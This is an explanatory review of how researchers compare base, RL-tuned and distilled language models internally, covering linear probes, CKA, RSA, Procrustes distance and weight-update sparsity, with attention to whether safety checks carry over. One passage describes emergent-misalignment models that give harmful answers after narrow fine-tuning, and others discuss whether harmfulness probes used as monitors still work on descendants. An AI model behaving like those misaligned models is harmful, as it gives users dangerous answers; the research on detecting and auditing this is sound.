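# Comparing the internal representations of base, RL-tuned and distilled language models

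## Base models, their descendants and what is compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as small pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. Developers usually make a new model by copying an existing model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) and training the copy further, so that it holds a conversation, refuses dangerous requests or works through mathematics. A *base model* is the model before this further training. The models that developers make from it are its *descendants*, and a popular base model can have many.

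Safety checks are slow and new descendants appear quickly, so an auditor who has checked one model wants to know how much of the check holds for the rest of its family. One way to find out is to compare the models' internals. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) calls this *model diffing*, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. The paper argues that these changes should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. It adds that many worrying behaviours, such as flattery of the user, emerge during fine-tuning.

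### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the true next token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, reports that the underlying base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

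Many developers then add *mid-training*, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and the final training that uses less data than pretraining but more than the final training. The data lean towards code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists handling long documents as another aim. *ReMiT* (2026) also associates the stage with a rapid fall in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to nearly zero.

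Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Some preference optimisation methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

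In *reasoning RL* a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question, 16 in this case, and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, and a right response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less. This can change behaviour a great deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by this method alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics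 competition.

*Reasoning distillation* is SFT on examples in which a stronger model, the teacher, wrote the reasoning. For small models, it takes less compute than RL and often works better. When DeepSeek tried both on the same 32-billion-parameter base, the distilled model scored 72.6% on the AIME and the RL model 47.0%.

### One family

Alibaba's Qwen team calls Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, a base model, although it was developed from another model. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team started from the general model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, which amounts to mid-training. An earlier instruction-tuned Qwen model had written part of that text. So "base" means that chat, safety and reasoning training have not started yet, but the model may already have been trained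 on text written by an assistant.

The Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with SFT on about 2.5 million worked solutions and on examples of using a Python interpreter, then with GRPO on 66,000 problems. For the RL stage, they kept only problems that their fine-tuned models had solved in two to five of eight attempts. The reward combined an answer checker with a reward model trained on right and wrong answers rather than on human preferences. "Instruction-tuned" models in this family have therefore had a good deal of reasoning RL, which may not be true in other families.

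DeepSeek made the other descendant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from the same base using only SFT. Training took two to three passes over some 800,000 samples averaging about 5,400 tokens. Each pass therefore covered about 4.3 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the mathematical text used to train the base.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made by training its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on text generated by its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Its name is misleading because none of its weights come from R1. R1 was itself trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights and a different design (a "mixture of experts", which uses only 37 billion of them for any one token).

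A safety test of R1 is weak evidence about the distilled models that share its name. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL in training R1 and used preference rewards only in the last RL stage. That stage also had a reward for harmlessness. The reasoning samples used to train the distilled models came from a checkpoint before that stage, so they could not pass on what R1 learned there about harmlessness. The distilled models were also trained on about 200,000 samples unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek took some of these from the training data of its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and they may have carried some safety training of their own.

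Each model's starting model also needs checking, because it may not be a base model. The largest of DeepSeek's six distilled models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already a chat model.

### Activations, directions and probes

At every layer, and for every token, a model computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B the list has 3,584 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Most comparisons use the *residual stream*, a running sum that passes from layer to layer. Each layer takes the current sum, computes two updates and adds them. Leaving out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this is:

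stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention mainly moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers on their own.

Researchers often find that a property of the input varies along a *direction* in activation space, meaning that activations lie further along that direction when the property is present. The idea that every concept works this way is an unproven hypothesis, but it describes many concepts well enough to be useful. Researchers can use such a direction to detect a property with a *linear probe*. They collect labelled prompts, record the activations and fit a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each entry of the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score w · x + b.

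In a model whose activations have only two numbers, harmless prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" might cluster around (1, 2), and harmful ones such as "How can I kill a person?" around (4, 3). The arrow from the first cluster to the second is (3, 1). A probe that uses this arrow as w, with b = −10, scores an activation x as w · x + b. The center of the harmless cluster scores −5 and the center of the harmful one +5, and the probe classifies any prompt that scores above zero as harmful.

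If further training moves every activation by (−1, 3), the clusters end up at (0, 5) and (3, 6). Each point has moved exactly as far as the two clusters were apart, but the scores are still −5 and +5 because the movement was at right angles to w. A smaller shift of (−2, 0), which is not at right angles to w, would change the scores to −11 and −1, so the probe would classify every harmful prompt as harmless. It would still rank the harmful prompts above the harmless ones. Many studies report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and AUC would not fall.

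### Why a shared starting point matters

These comparisons assume that each number in one model's activation corresponds to the number in the same position in the other's. This is reasonable for a base model and its descendant, because the descendant began as an exact copy and training then adjusted its weights.

Dumas and colleagues have direct evidence that the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B use related coordinates. They replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time, and the hybrids kept working, which would be unlikely if the coordinates were unrelated. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions. When asked who had trained it, it answered OpenAI at the early stages of replacement, and correctly answered Google only once the replacement had passed layer 20 to 25. Subtracting one model's activations from another's can also be informative.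 In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent given these differences could work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuned model was compared with the original base model and had also been through chat training.

R1's activations cannot be subtracted from those of its Qwen student because the two have different lengths. Having the same length, or even the same architecture, helps little if the models did not start from the same weights. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) matched separately pretrained models coordinate by coordinate and got an average alignment score of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's axes. Two copies of a small model, Pythia-160M, pretrained from different random starting weights, reached only 0.30. To compare models without shared starting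 weights, researchers need measures that don't rely on matched coordinates, such as CKA and RSA, which compare how each model arranges the same set of inputs.

Even within a family, both models must receive the same tokens for a careful comparison. Chat models normally get their input inside a template with special markers, which a base model has not learned to use. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gave all models raw text without the template. This keeps the inputs identical, but people rarely use chat models this way, and Dumas and colleagues found that the template markers matter a lot to what chat training changes.

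### Four things that can stay the same

At least four things can change between two models, and each can change without the others, so asking whether they are the same inside is too vague to answer.

Researchers can compare four aspects of these models. The first is their *outputs*, the text they write in reply to a given prompt. The second is the *geometry* of their activations, meaning where the activations lie and how far apart they are. The third is which *features* are present, or which properties of the input each model represents. Researchers extract features with trained dictionaries called sparse autoencoders and crosscoders. The fourth is the *computation* that causes a behaviour, meaning which components act on which information to produce, for example, a refusal.

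Two models can produce identical outputs through different computations. Barez and colleagues point out that one model may rely on robust features and another on a brittle shortcut, with no difference on the test set. A small geometric change along a direction that later layers depend on can also alter the reply while barely affecting an average over 3,584 coordinates. And a model can have a feature without showing the behaviour one would expect from it. Tsatsos cites two studies that found structure related to refusal in base models, before any training to refuse.

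The measured size of a change is a poor guide to which of these has happened. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared each model's activations with its base model's, prompt by prompt, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction). The cosine was 0.9998 or above for RL-trained checkpoints and between 0.79 and 0.96 for distilled models. The base-model probes that Tsatsos tested still worked on the distilled models, although one would expect them to fail given the lower cosines.

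### What carrying over could mean

Suppose someone has checked Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, or its base model, and wants to rely on that check for the distilled model. They might be hoping for three different things.

One hope is that the *test result holds*, meaning that the new model refuses the same harmful prompts as often as the old one. Checking this requires rerunning the test on the new model, but not examining its internals. Barez and colleagues note that once the weights change, an existing evaluation describes an earlier snapshot rather than the model now running. DeepSeek warns in its paper that further fine-tuning of a public model can compromise its safety protections.

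Or they might hope that the *detector still works*, meaning that a probe that reads harmfulness from the base model's activations can be used unchanged on the new model. This requires what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that the descendant keeps the base's representation of harmfulness closely enough for the old probe to separate safe from unsafe prompts. Across four families, distillation and instruction tuning turned the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, while the AUC of the unchanged probe moved by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. This is encouraging for anyone who runs such a monitor, but Tsatsos did not measure whether the distilled models refuse harmful requests, and a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

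The most demanding hope is that the *same mechanism still produces the behaviour*. An auditor needs this to intervene on the mechanism, or to expect the behaviour on untested inputs. Correlation is not enough to show this, so researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect. For example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines models that give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In three such models, fine-tuned separately from a common base architecture, three of the five most important attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) were in the same positions. Replacing the selected heads' contributions with the base model's substantially reduced the harmful answers. But the paper claims only that the heads are partly interchangeable, not that the models carry out identical computations.

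The last of these three does not guarantee the other two. A descendant could keep the whole refusal mechanism and still refuse less often if later training has weakened the signal that triggers it.

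## How CKA and RSA measure similarity, and what they miss

Many studies score how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, even when the models share coordinates. Two common scores are centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). Each reduces millions of numbers to one, which falls if two prompts lie close together in one model and far apart in the other.

### Computing the scores

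*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. The researcher feeds the same inputs to both models and records one activation vector per input at a chosen layer. This gives a table X for the first model and a table Y for the second, each with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. The researcher then centres the tables by subtracting each column's average, so that only differences between inputs count.

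Then, for each model, the researcher takes the dot product of every pair of rows. The results fill a square table, K for the first model and L for the second. An entry is large and positive if two inputs lie far from the average in the same direction, and negative if they lie on opposite sides. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two square tables, reading each as one long list of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

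The same number comes from ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. This is *linear* CKA, the usual version. Other versions replace the dot product with another function, such as the RBF kernel, which can give more weight to nearby inputs.

RSA comes from neuroscience and uses distances. For each model, the researcher fills a table with the distance d between every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two tables:

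RSA = Spearman correlation of dᵢⱼ in model A with dᵢⱼ in model B, over all pairs i < j

Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the distances, so RSA is 1 whenever the pairs have the same order, from closest to farthest, in both models. The distance can be Euclidean or correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activations.

Rotating all of a model's activations does not change CKA. Neither does reflecting them, multiplying them all by one number or adding the same vector to each. The same is true of RSA with Euclidean distances. (Correlation distance is a partial exception, because rotation can change it.)

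Kornblith and colleagues had good reason to want this, since they were comparing networks with different starting weights. They did not want a score that stays the same under every invertible linear change, such as stretching some directions more than others, because they proved that such a score cannot distinguish models once activations have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. They also trained ten image classifiers from different random weights and, for a given layer of one, looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation, an older technique.

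However, a base model and a model trained from it share coordinates, and a probe trained on the base model depends on them. If the further training rotates the representations, the probe can fail on the new model even though CKA stays at 1.

### Four prompts

Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers, and four prompts produce the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first number marks the topic, say computing or medicine. The second is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. A probe that uses only the second number classifies all four prompts correctly. Both numbers average zero across the prompts, so centring changes nothing.

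Now suppose that further training erases the second number, leaving (10, 0) twice and (−10, 0) twice. The model no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. But in the table of dot products, the first row only changes from 101, 99, −99, −101 to 100, 100, −100, −100, and the other rows change just as little. Adding up all 16 entries gives:

CKA = 160,000 ÷ √(160,016 × 160,000) ≈ 0.99995

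RSA with Euclidean distances falls further, to about 0.87. Erasing the harm number changes the six distances from 2, 2, 20, 20, 20.1 and 20.1 to 0, 0, 20, 20, 20 and 20, so the last four, which had two different ranks, are now tied. The drop is partly due to the choice of example. If the topic number varied smoothly over thousands of prompts, erasing the harm number would hardly change the order of the distances, and RSA would stay near 1 too.

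If training flips the sign of the second number instead, both scores are exactly 1, because a flip is a reflection. A new probe would work perfectly on the changed model, but the old one would get every prompt wrong.

The scores can also fall when the old probe still works. If training moves the two harmful prompts 100 units further along the second axis, to (10, 101) and (−10, 101), the probe still classifies all four prompts correctly, but CKA drops to about 0.05 and RSA to 0.5.

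Therefore, neither a score near 1 nor a low score shows whether a low-variance safety signal survived. For CKA, this is because directions with more variance get more weight. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CKA as a sum over pairs of *principal components*, which are the directions along which a set of activations varies, ordered from most to least variance. Each pair's weight is the product of the two variances. In the original four prompts, the topic number is 10 times as large as the harm number, so its variance is 100 times as large and its weight in the score is 10,000 times as large.

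### The same errors in trained networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, carried out a similar erasure on BERT, an early language model from Google. They deleted principal components from the last layer's 768-dimensional activations, starting with the smallest. For comparison, they measured the CKA distance (1 minus CKA) between BERT models pretrained from different random weights. The distance between the original and reduced activations exceeded this baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

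Later papers report similar results. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) describes a similar test on an image classifier, in which CKA did not detect the loss until 99% of components had been removed. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), language representations reduced to their top 300 components still had a CKA of 0.993 with the originals. Ding and colleagues' threshold is lenient for comparing a base model with its descendant, since two separately pretrained models probably differ more. A study of one model family could use a stricter threshold and might detect the loss earlier.

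Two data sets can have a high CKA score even when one encodes less of the relevant information. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. On one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1 even though a decoder recovered the monkey's task (attending to colour or to motion) less well from the adjusted noise than from the recordings. They found no cutoff for a "good" score that held across measures and data sets.

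Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the opposite error, where CKA falls although little of importance has changed. They proved that moving some inputs far enough in one direction drives CKA towards a limit that is usually small, even if the moved inputs keep their positions relative to one another. A single outlier can lower CKA in this way.

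They then tried it on an image classifier's activations for 10,000 training images, moving the activations for a group of images in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA quickly fell to 0, although one linear classifier still labelled both the original and altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but only when they moved a long way.

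Davari and colleagues could also set CKA scores almost at will. They retrained a network to keep its outputs while making the grid of CKA values between its layers form a picture, such as a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. Nobody trains language models this way, and Davari and colleagues accept that some of their problem cases may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution with public models whose training is unknown, and recommend using several measures together.

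CKA can still be useful for comparing closely related models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned from one pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test, but some relied on word overlap between the two sentences and failed a test built to expose this shortcut. The paper took the ten models that scored best on the harder test and the ten that scored worst, and compared their activations on ordinary sentences. In the later layers, CKA distinguished between pairs of models in the same group and pairs with one model from each group.

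CKA distance is only loosely related to behaviour, though. Ding and colleagues compared these 100 models with the one that did best on the harder test, and found a correlation of 0.46 between CKA distance and the gap in accuracy. For models that also differed in pretraining, the correlations on two other tests were only 0.23 and 0.12.

### Similar activations, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar activations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Their main results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

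CKA was higher on hard problems, which at most 4 of the 14 models solved (0.897), than on easy ones, which at least 10 solved (0.830). It was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906), so high CKA did not mean that two models would agree. The gap between hard and easy problems varied by subject. It was reversed in mathematics (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones) and was only 0.007 for common sense. The four subjects' gaps average about 0.02, so the overall gap of 0.067 may partly reflect a different mix of subjects among hard and easy problems.

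The difference between layers was much larger. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode their input similarly but diverge as they produce an answer.

They also claim that models share information about whether an answer will be correct but hardly use it. The evidence is weaker here. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another, but a probe this weak may have found the wrong directions.

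As a control, Usama and Chang measured models with random, untrained weights and found an average CKA of 0.864 between them, against 0.612 for the trained models. A score that high can therefore come from the architecture alone. They compared models from different families or of different sizes, so their results can't tell us what CKA to expect between a base model and its descendant. A descendant starts as a copy of its base, so their CKA starts at 1, and the score after training is best compared with that of another training run from the same base.

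### Nearby and distant prompts

Global scores can also hide differences in how models represent similar inputs. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 7 billion weights. It applies RSA to two sets of 10,000 sentences from the web, with about 50 million pairs per set. Most pairs of random sentences are barely related, so ordinary RSA mainly tests whether models represent broad differences, such as topic, in the same way.

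Wu and Khosla therefore repeated the correlation using only pairs that at least one model places close together. The score was about 0.10 when they used each sentence's 50 nearest neighbours, compared with 0.53 for all pairs. It rose to 0.31 when they expanded the neighbourhood to a fifth of the sentences. Some of this gap may be statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when the distances cover a narrower range, and because a pair counts as local even if only one model places it close. But Wu and Khosla also show that the local score is higher for some artificial data, so the method does not always produce this gap.

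This matters for safety because the important distinctions are often between similar prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", which share most of their words. The distance from each of these prompts to a cake recipe could be similar in two models even if the distance between the two prompts is very different.

In a second experiment, Wu and Khosla changed the meaning of the sentences given to one model but not the other. Changes such as turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" into "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what, for example from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely changed RSA. The score for natural text therefore gave little evidence about whether the models represent who did what in similar ways. Their models were mostly pretrained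 separately, so RSA would probably be higher between models from the same family.

### Choices that change a score

The text that researchers feed in determines what a score can detect. If all the prompts in the four-prompt example were harmless, the harm number would be −1 throughout. Centring would turn that column into zeros, so erasing the harm number would not affect CKA. A comparison that uses only mathematics problems has a similar limitation, since few of them are harmful. The choice of text also affects scores for ordinary sentences. Wu and Khosla got an RSA of 0.48 for varied sentences and 0.33 within groups of sentences that shared a grammatical form.

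Most models compute an activation for every token, so researchers must also choose how to get one per prompt, which is called *pooling*. Wu and Khosla averaged over all tokens, which can dilute a signal that appears at only a few of them. Usama and Chang used the prompt's last token, just before the model starts its answer. Before the first layer, a token's activation does not depend on the words before it, so if all prompts end with the same token, their activations are identical and there are no differences to compare. This may be why Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.000 there, although they attribute it to the models' different vocabularies.

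The choice of layer can matter more than any of these. An average over all layers would have hidden the drop from 0.875 to 0.274 in Usama and Chang's study. Wu and Khosla used each model's penultimate layer for their main results, but found that changing "nobody" to "a person" had the smallest effect in the first layer and the largest in the middle of the network.

*Sample size* has a less obvious effect: too few prompts can push CKA up. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small number of random vectors are almost all at right angles to one another. The tables K and L then look alike, with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, even if the two models have nothing in common. For pure random noise with p coordinates and n prompts, CKA comes out at about:

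p ÷ (p + n)

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's activations have 3,584 coordinates. With that many, two unrelated sets of noise would score about 0.95 on 200 prompts and 0.26 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their scores are inflated less. Brown and colleagues corrected for the inflation with an unbiased estimator.

The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of vision models, linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Language model studies often use far fewer prompts. Usama and Chang recomputed CKA on random subsets of their problems and found their main pattern stable with 100 or more problems per subject, but this check does not remove a bias that affects all the subsets.

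### Procrustes distance and linear predictivity

Two other measures can supplement CKA and RSA. *Procrustes distance* finds the rotation or reflection R that brings one model's activations A as close as possible to the other's, B, and measures what is left:

Procrustes distance² = the smallest possible ‖B − RA‖²

Researchers usually centre both tables and scale them to the same overall size before computing Procrustes distance. It still gives more weight to directions with high variance, but the weighting is much less steep than CKA's. When training erases the harm number in the four-prompt example, the corresponding similarity score is 0.995, about 100 times as far below 1 as CKA's. In Ding and colleagues' BERT test, Procrustes distance detected the damage earlier than CKA, but only after they had deleted about 85% of the components and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 70%.

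*Linear predictivity* allows any linear map, including one that stretches some directions, and measures how well one model's activations predict the other's on inputs not used to fit the map. The score can differ depending on which model predicts the other, which can reveal lost information. In the example, the original activations predict the erased ones perfectly, but the erased ones cannot predict the original harm number. The erased activations still account for 99% of the total variance in the originals, so a researcher who looked only at the total could miss the loss. Checking each direction of interest separately avoids this.

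Neither measure detects the flipped sign, because both fit a new mapping between the two models, and the mapping flips the sign back. To find out whether an old probe still works, a researcher has to run it unchanged, without realigning the coordinates.

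## What whole-model measurements show after RL and after other training

Researchers first used these scores to study fine-tuning in BERT and similar models. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant and colleagues used RSA and probes and found that fine-tuning mainly changed BERT's upper layers, although training it to parse sentences changed most of the network. Fine-tuning had less effect on the representations of sentences unlike the training data. Phang and colleagues (2021) used CKA on two of BERT's successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT. After fine-tuning, the later layers closely resembled one another, and removing the top few did not hurt performance.

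Those models each learned one narrow task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Newer studies compare whole stages of training.

### Mid-training and RL in three models

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of mid-training and RL separately. They mid-trained public base models on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science, then applied GRPO. They computed linear CKA between the checkpoints of three models with about 8 billion weights each. Granite 3.3 and Llama 3.1 are ordinary transformers. Nemotron-H mostly replaces attention with Mamba layers, which carry forward a running summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each one.

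Runwal and colleagues ran each checkpoint on the same 200 Wikipedia passages, 200 web pages and 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They averaged the activations over all tokens and computed CKA at every layer. The lowest CKA at any layer between the mid-trained and RL checkpoints ranged from 0.9993 to 0.9999, depending on the model and the text. Mid-training changed the models far more. The table gives the lowest CKA on the GSM8K questions and the share of attempts that solved problems from MATH500, a harder mathematics test.

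| Model | CKA, base and mid-trained | CKA, mid-trained and RL | Solved by base | Solved by mid-trained | Solved by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | about 0.63 | 0.9997 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | about 0.78 | 0.9996 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | about 0.41 | 0.9993 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 0.55 rather than 0.63 for Granite.) As in the BERT studies, the largest changes came late in the network, in the last layer for Granite and at layer 48 of 52 for Nemotron-H. Llama's lowest score was 0.71, at layer 29, on web pages rather than mathematics. At every layer, the RL model was about as far from the base model as the mid-trained model was.

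Using only 200 prompts biases CKA upward, and the resampling Runwal and colleagues used to check their scores does not correct for this. But the same method gave 0.41 for mid-training, so the bias alone can't explain the scores near 1.

The change in CKA predicted the change in behaviour poorly, most clearly in Nemotron-H. Mid-training rearranged the model's activations and slightly lowered its pass rate, while RL left CKA at 0.9993 and raised the pass rate by 21 points.

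Llama's rise from 43.1% to 64.6% is also large, but some of it may come from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics, because this test cut answers off at 7,680 tokens. In a separate evaluation with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, Llama scored 73.5% before RL and about 77% after it. Mid-trained models sometimes got stuck in loops, and the RL reward penalised repetition and failure to stop. The gains were larger in science. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, RL raised Llama from 21% to 36% and Granite from 29% to about 52%.

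### Why CKA can stay near 1 while behaviour changes

Both checkpoints read identical text for the CKA scores. In the mathematics test, each model wrote its own reasoning and continued from it, so small differences could build up. If RL changes the model's choice at one token in a thousand, the chance of at least one change in a 1,000-token answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After the first change, the two models are reading different text, and their activations would differ even if their weights were the same. Scores on fixed text therefore don't measure how similar the activations are when people use the models.

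Averaging over tokens also hides changes. If RL moves the activation at only one token in a hundred, for example where the model decides whether to check its work, the average moves a hundredth as far as that activation does. CKA is even less sensitive. For small changes, 1 − CKA is roughly proportional to the square of the movement, so a movement one hundredth as large lowers CKA by about one ten-thousandth as much.

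These scores are therefore weak evidence about safety. In the four-prompt example, completely erasing the harm number left CKA at 0.99995, about as high as the scores after RL. Runwal and colleagues also used general text and mathematics questions, so they did not test whether RL preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Their results support the narrower claim that these RL runs barely changed how the models arrange their representations of ordinary text. Tsatsos's cosines of 0.9998 or above for RL-trained checkpoints are consistent with this.

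### How many weights RL changes

The weights changed very little too. Runwal and colleagues measured the change in each weight matrix W as:

relative change = ‖W after − W before‖ ÷ ‖W before‖

For Granite, this averaged 0.175 for mid-training and 0.0003 for RL, a ratio of about 580. For Nemotron-H, the ratio was about 370. Mid-training changed over 90% of the weights by more than 1% of their value, compared with roughly 5% for RL.

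The size of the weight change did not predict behaviour either. When Runwal and colleagues applied RL to Granite's base model without mid-training, the weights moved about as far (0.0004) and in the same parts of the network as when RL followed mid-training. But the resulting model scored about 37 points lower in mathematics than the model that had both stages.

An earlier paper suggested that RL changes few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL or preference optimisation. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this count, 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps.

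The changed weights were spread over almost all layers. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Both new models scored at least as well as the originals, and every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the original run. They concluded that RL trains a small "subnetwork" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

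Later work attributes much of this to rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that an update must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value, or about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical RL step is about 0.000003, roughly 13 times smaller than that threshold.

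Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps can add up until the rounded value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, meaning that changing them would affect the training objective, but about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the rounding explanation by repeating their RL training in a 32-bit format. Performance was identical, but none of the weights stayed the same.

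The fixed cutoff of 0.00001 also distorts the count, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a cutoff that scales with the weight and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. RL still leaves clearly more weights unchanged than SFT, but on recent models the difference is smaller than the first paper suggested. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights started to change.

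The unchanged weights in a released bfloat16 model are identical to their values before RL, mostly because their updates were too small to change the stored values rather than because RL updated only a few weights.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes fall in similar places each time. They compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight distilled model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. RL also rotated the main directions of the weight matrices less than SFT did.

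*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two RL models are nearly at right angles to each other. This is compatible with both runs changing the same weights, because they can push those weights in different directions. One would also expect nearly right angles between two unrelated lists of millions of numbers. An auditor who knows which weights RL changed in one model therefore can't infer how RL changed those weights in another.

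### RL and SFT on the same problems

Mid-training is much longer than RL, so comparing the two does not show whether RL changes a model unusually little. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a closer comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems with either RL or SFT. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. For SFT, they used solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the right answer. They trained one SFT model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, and another on solutions from its ordinary mode.

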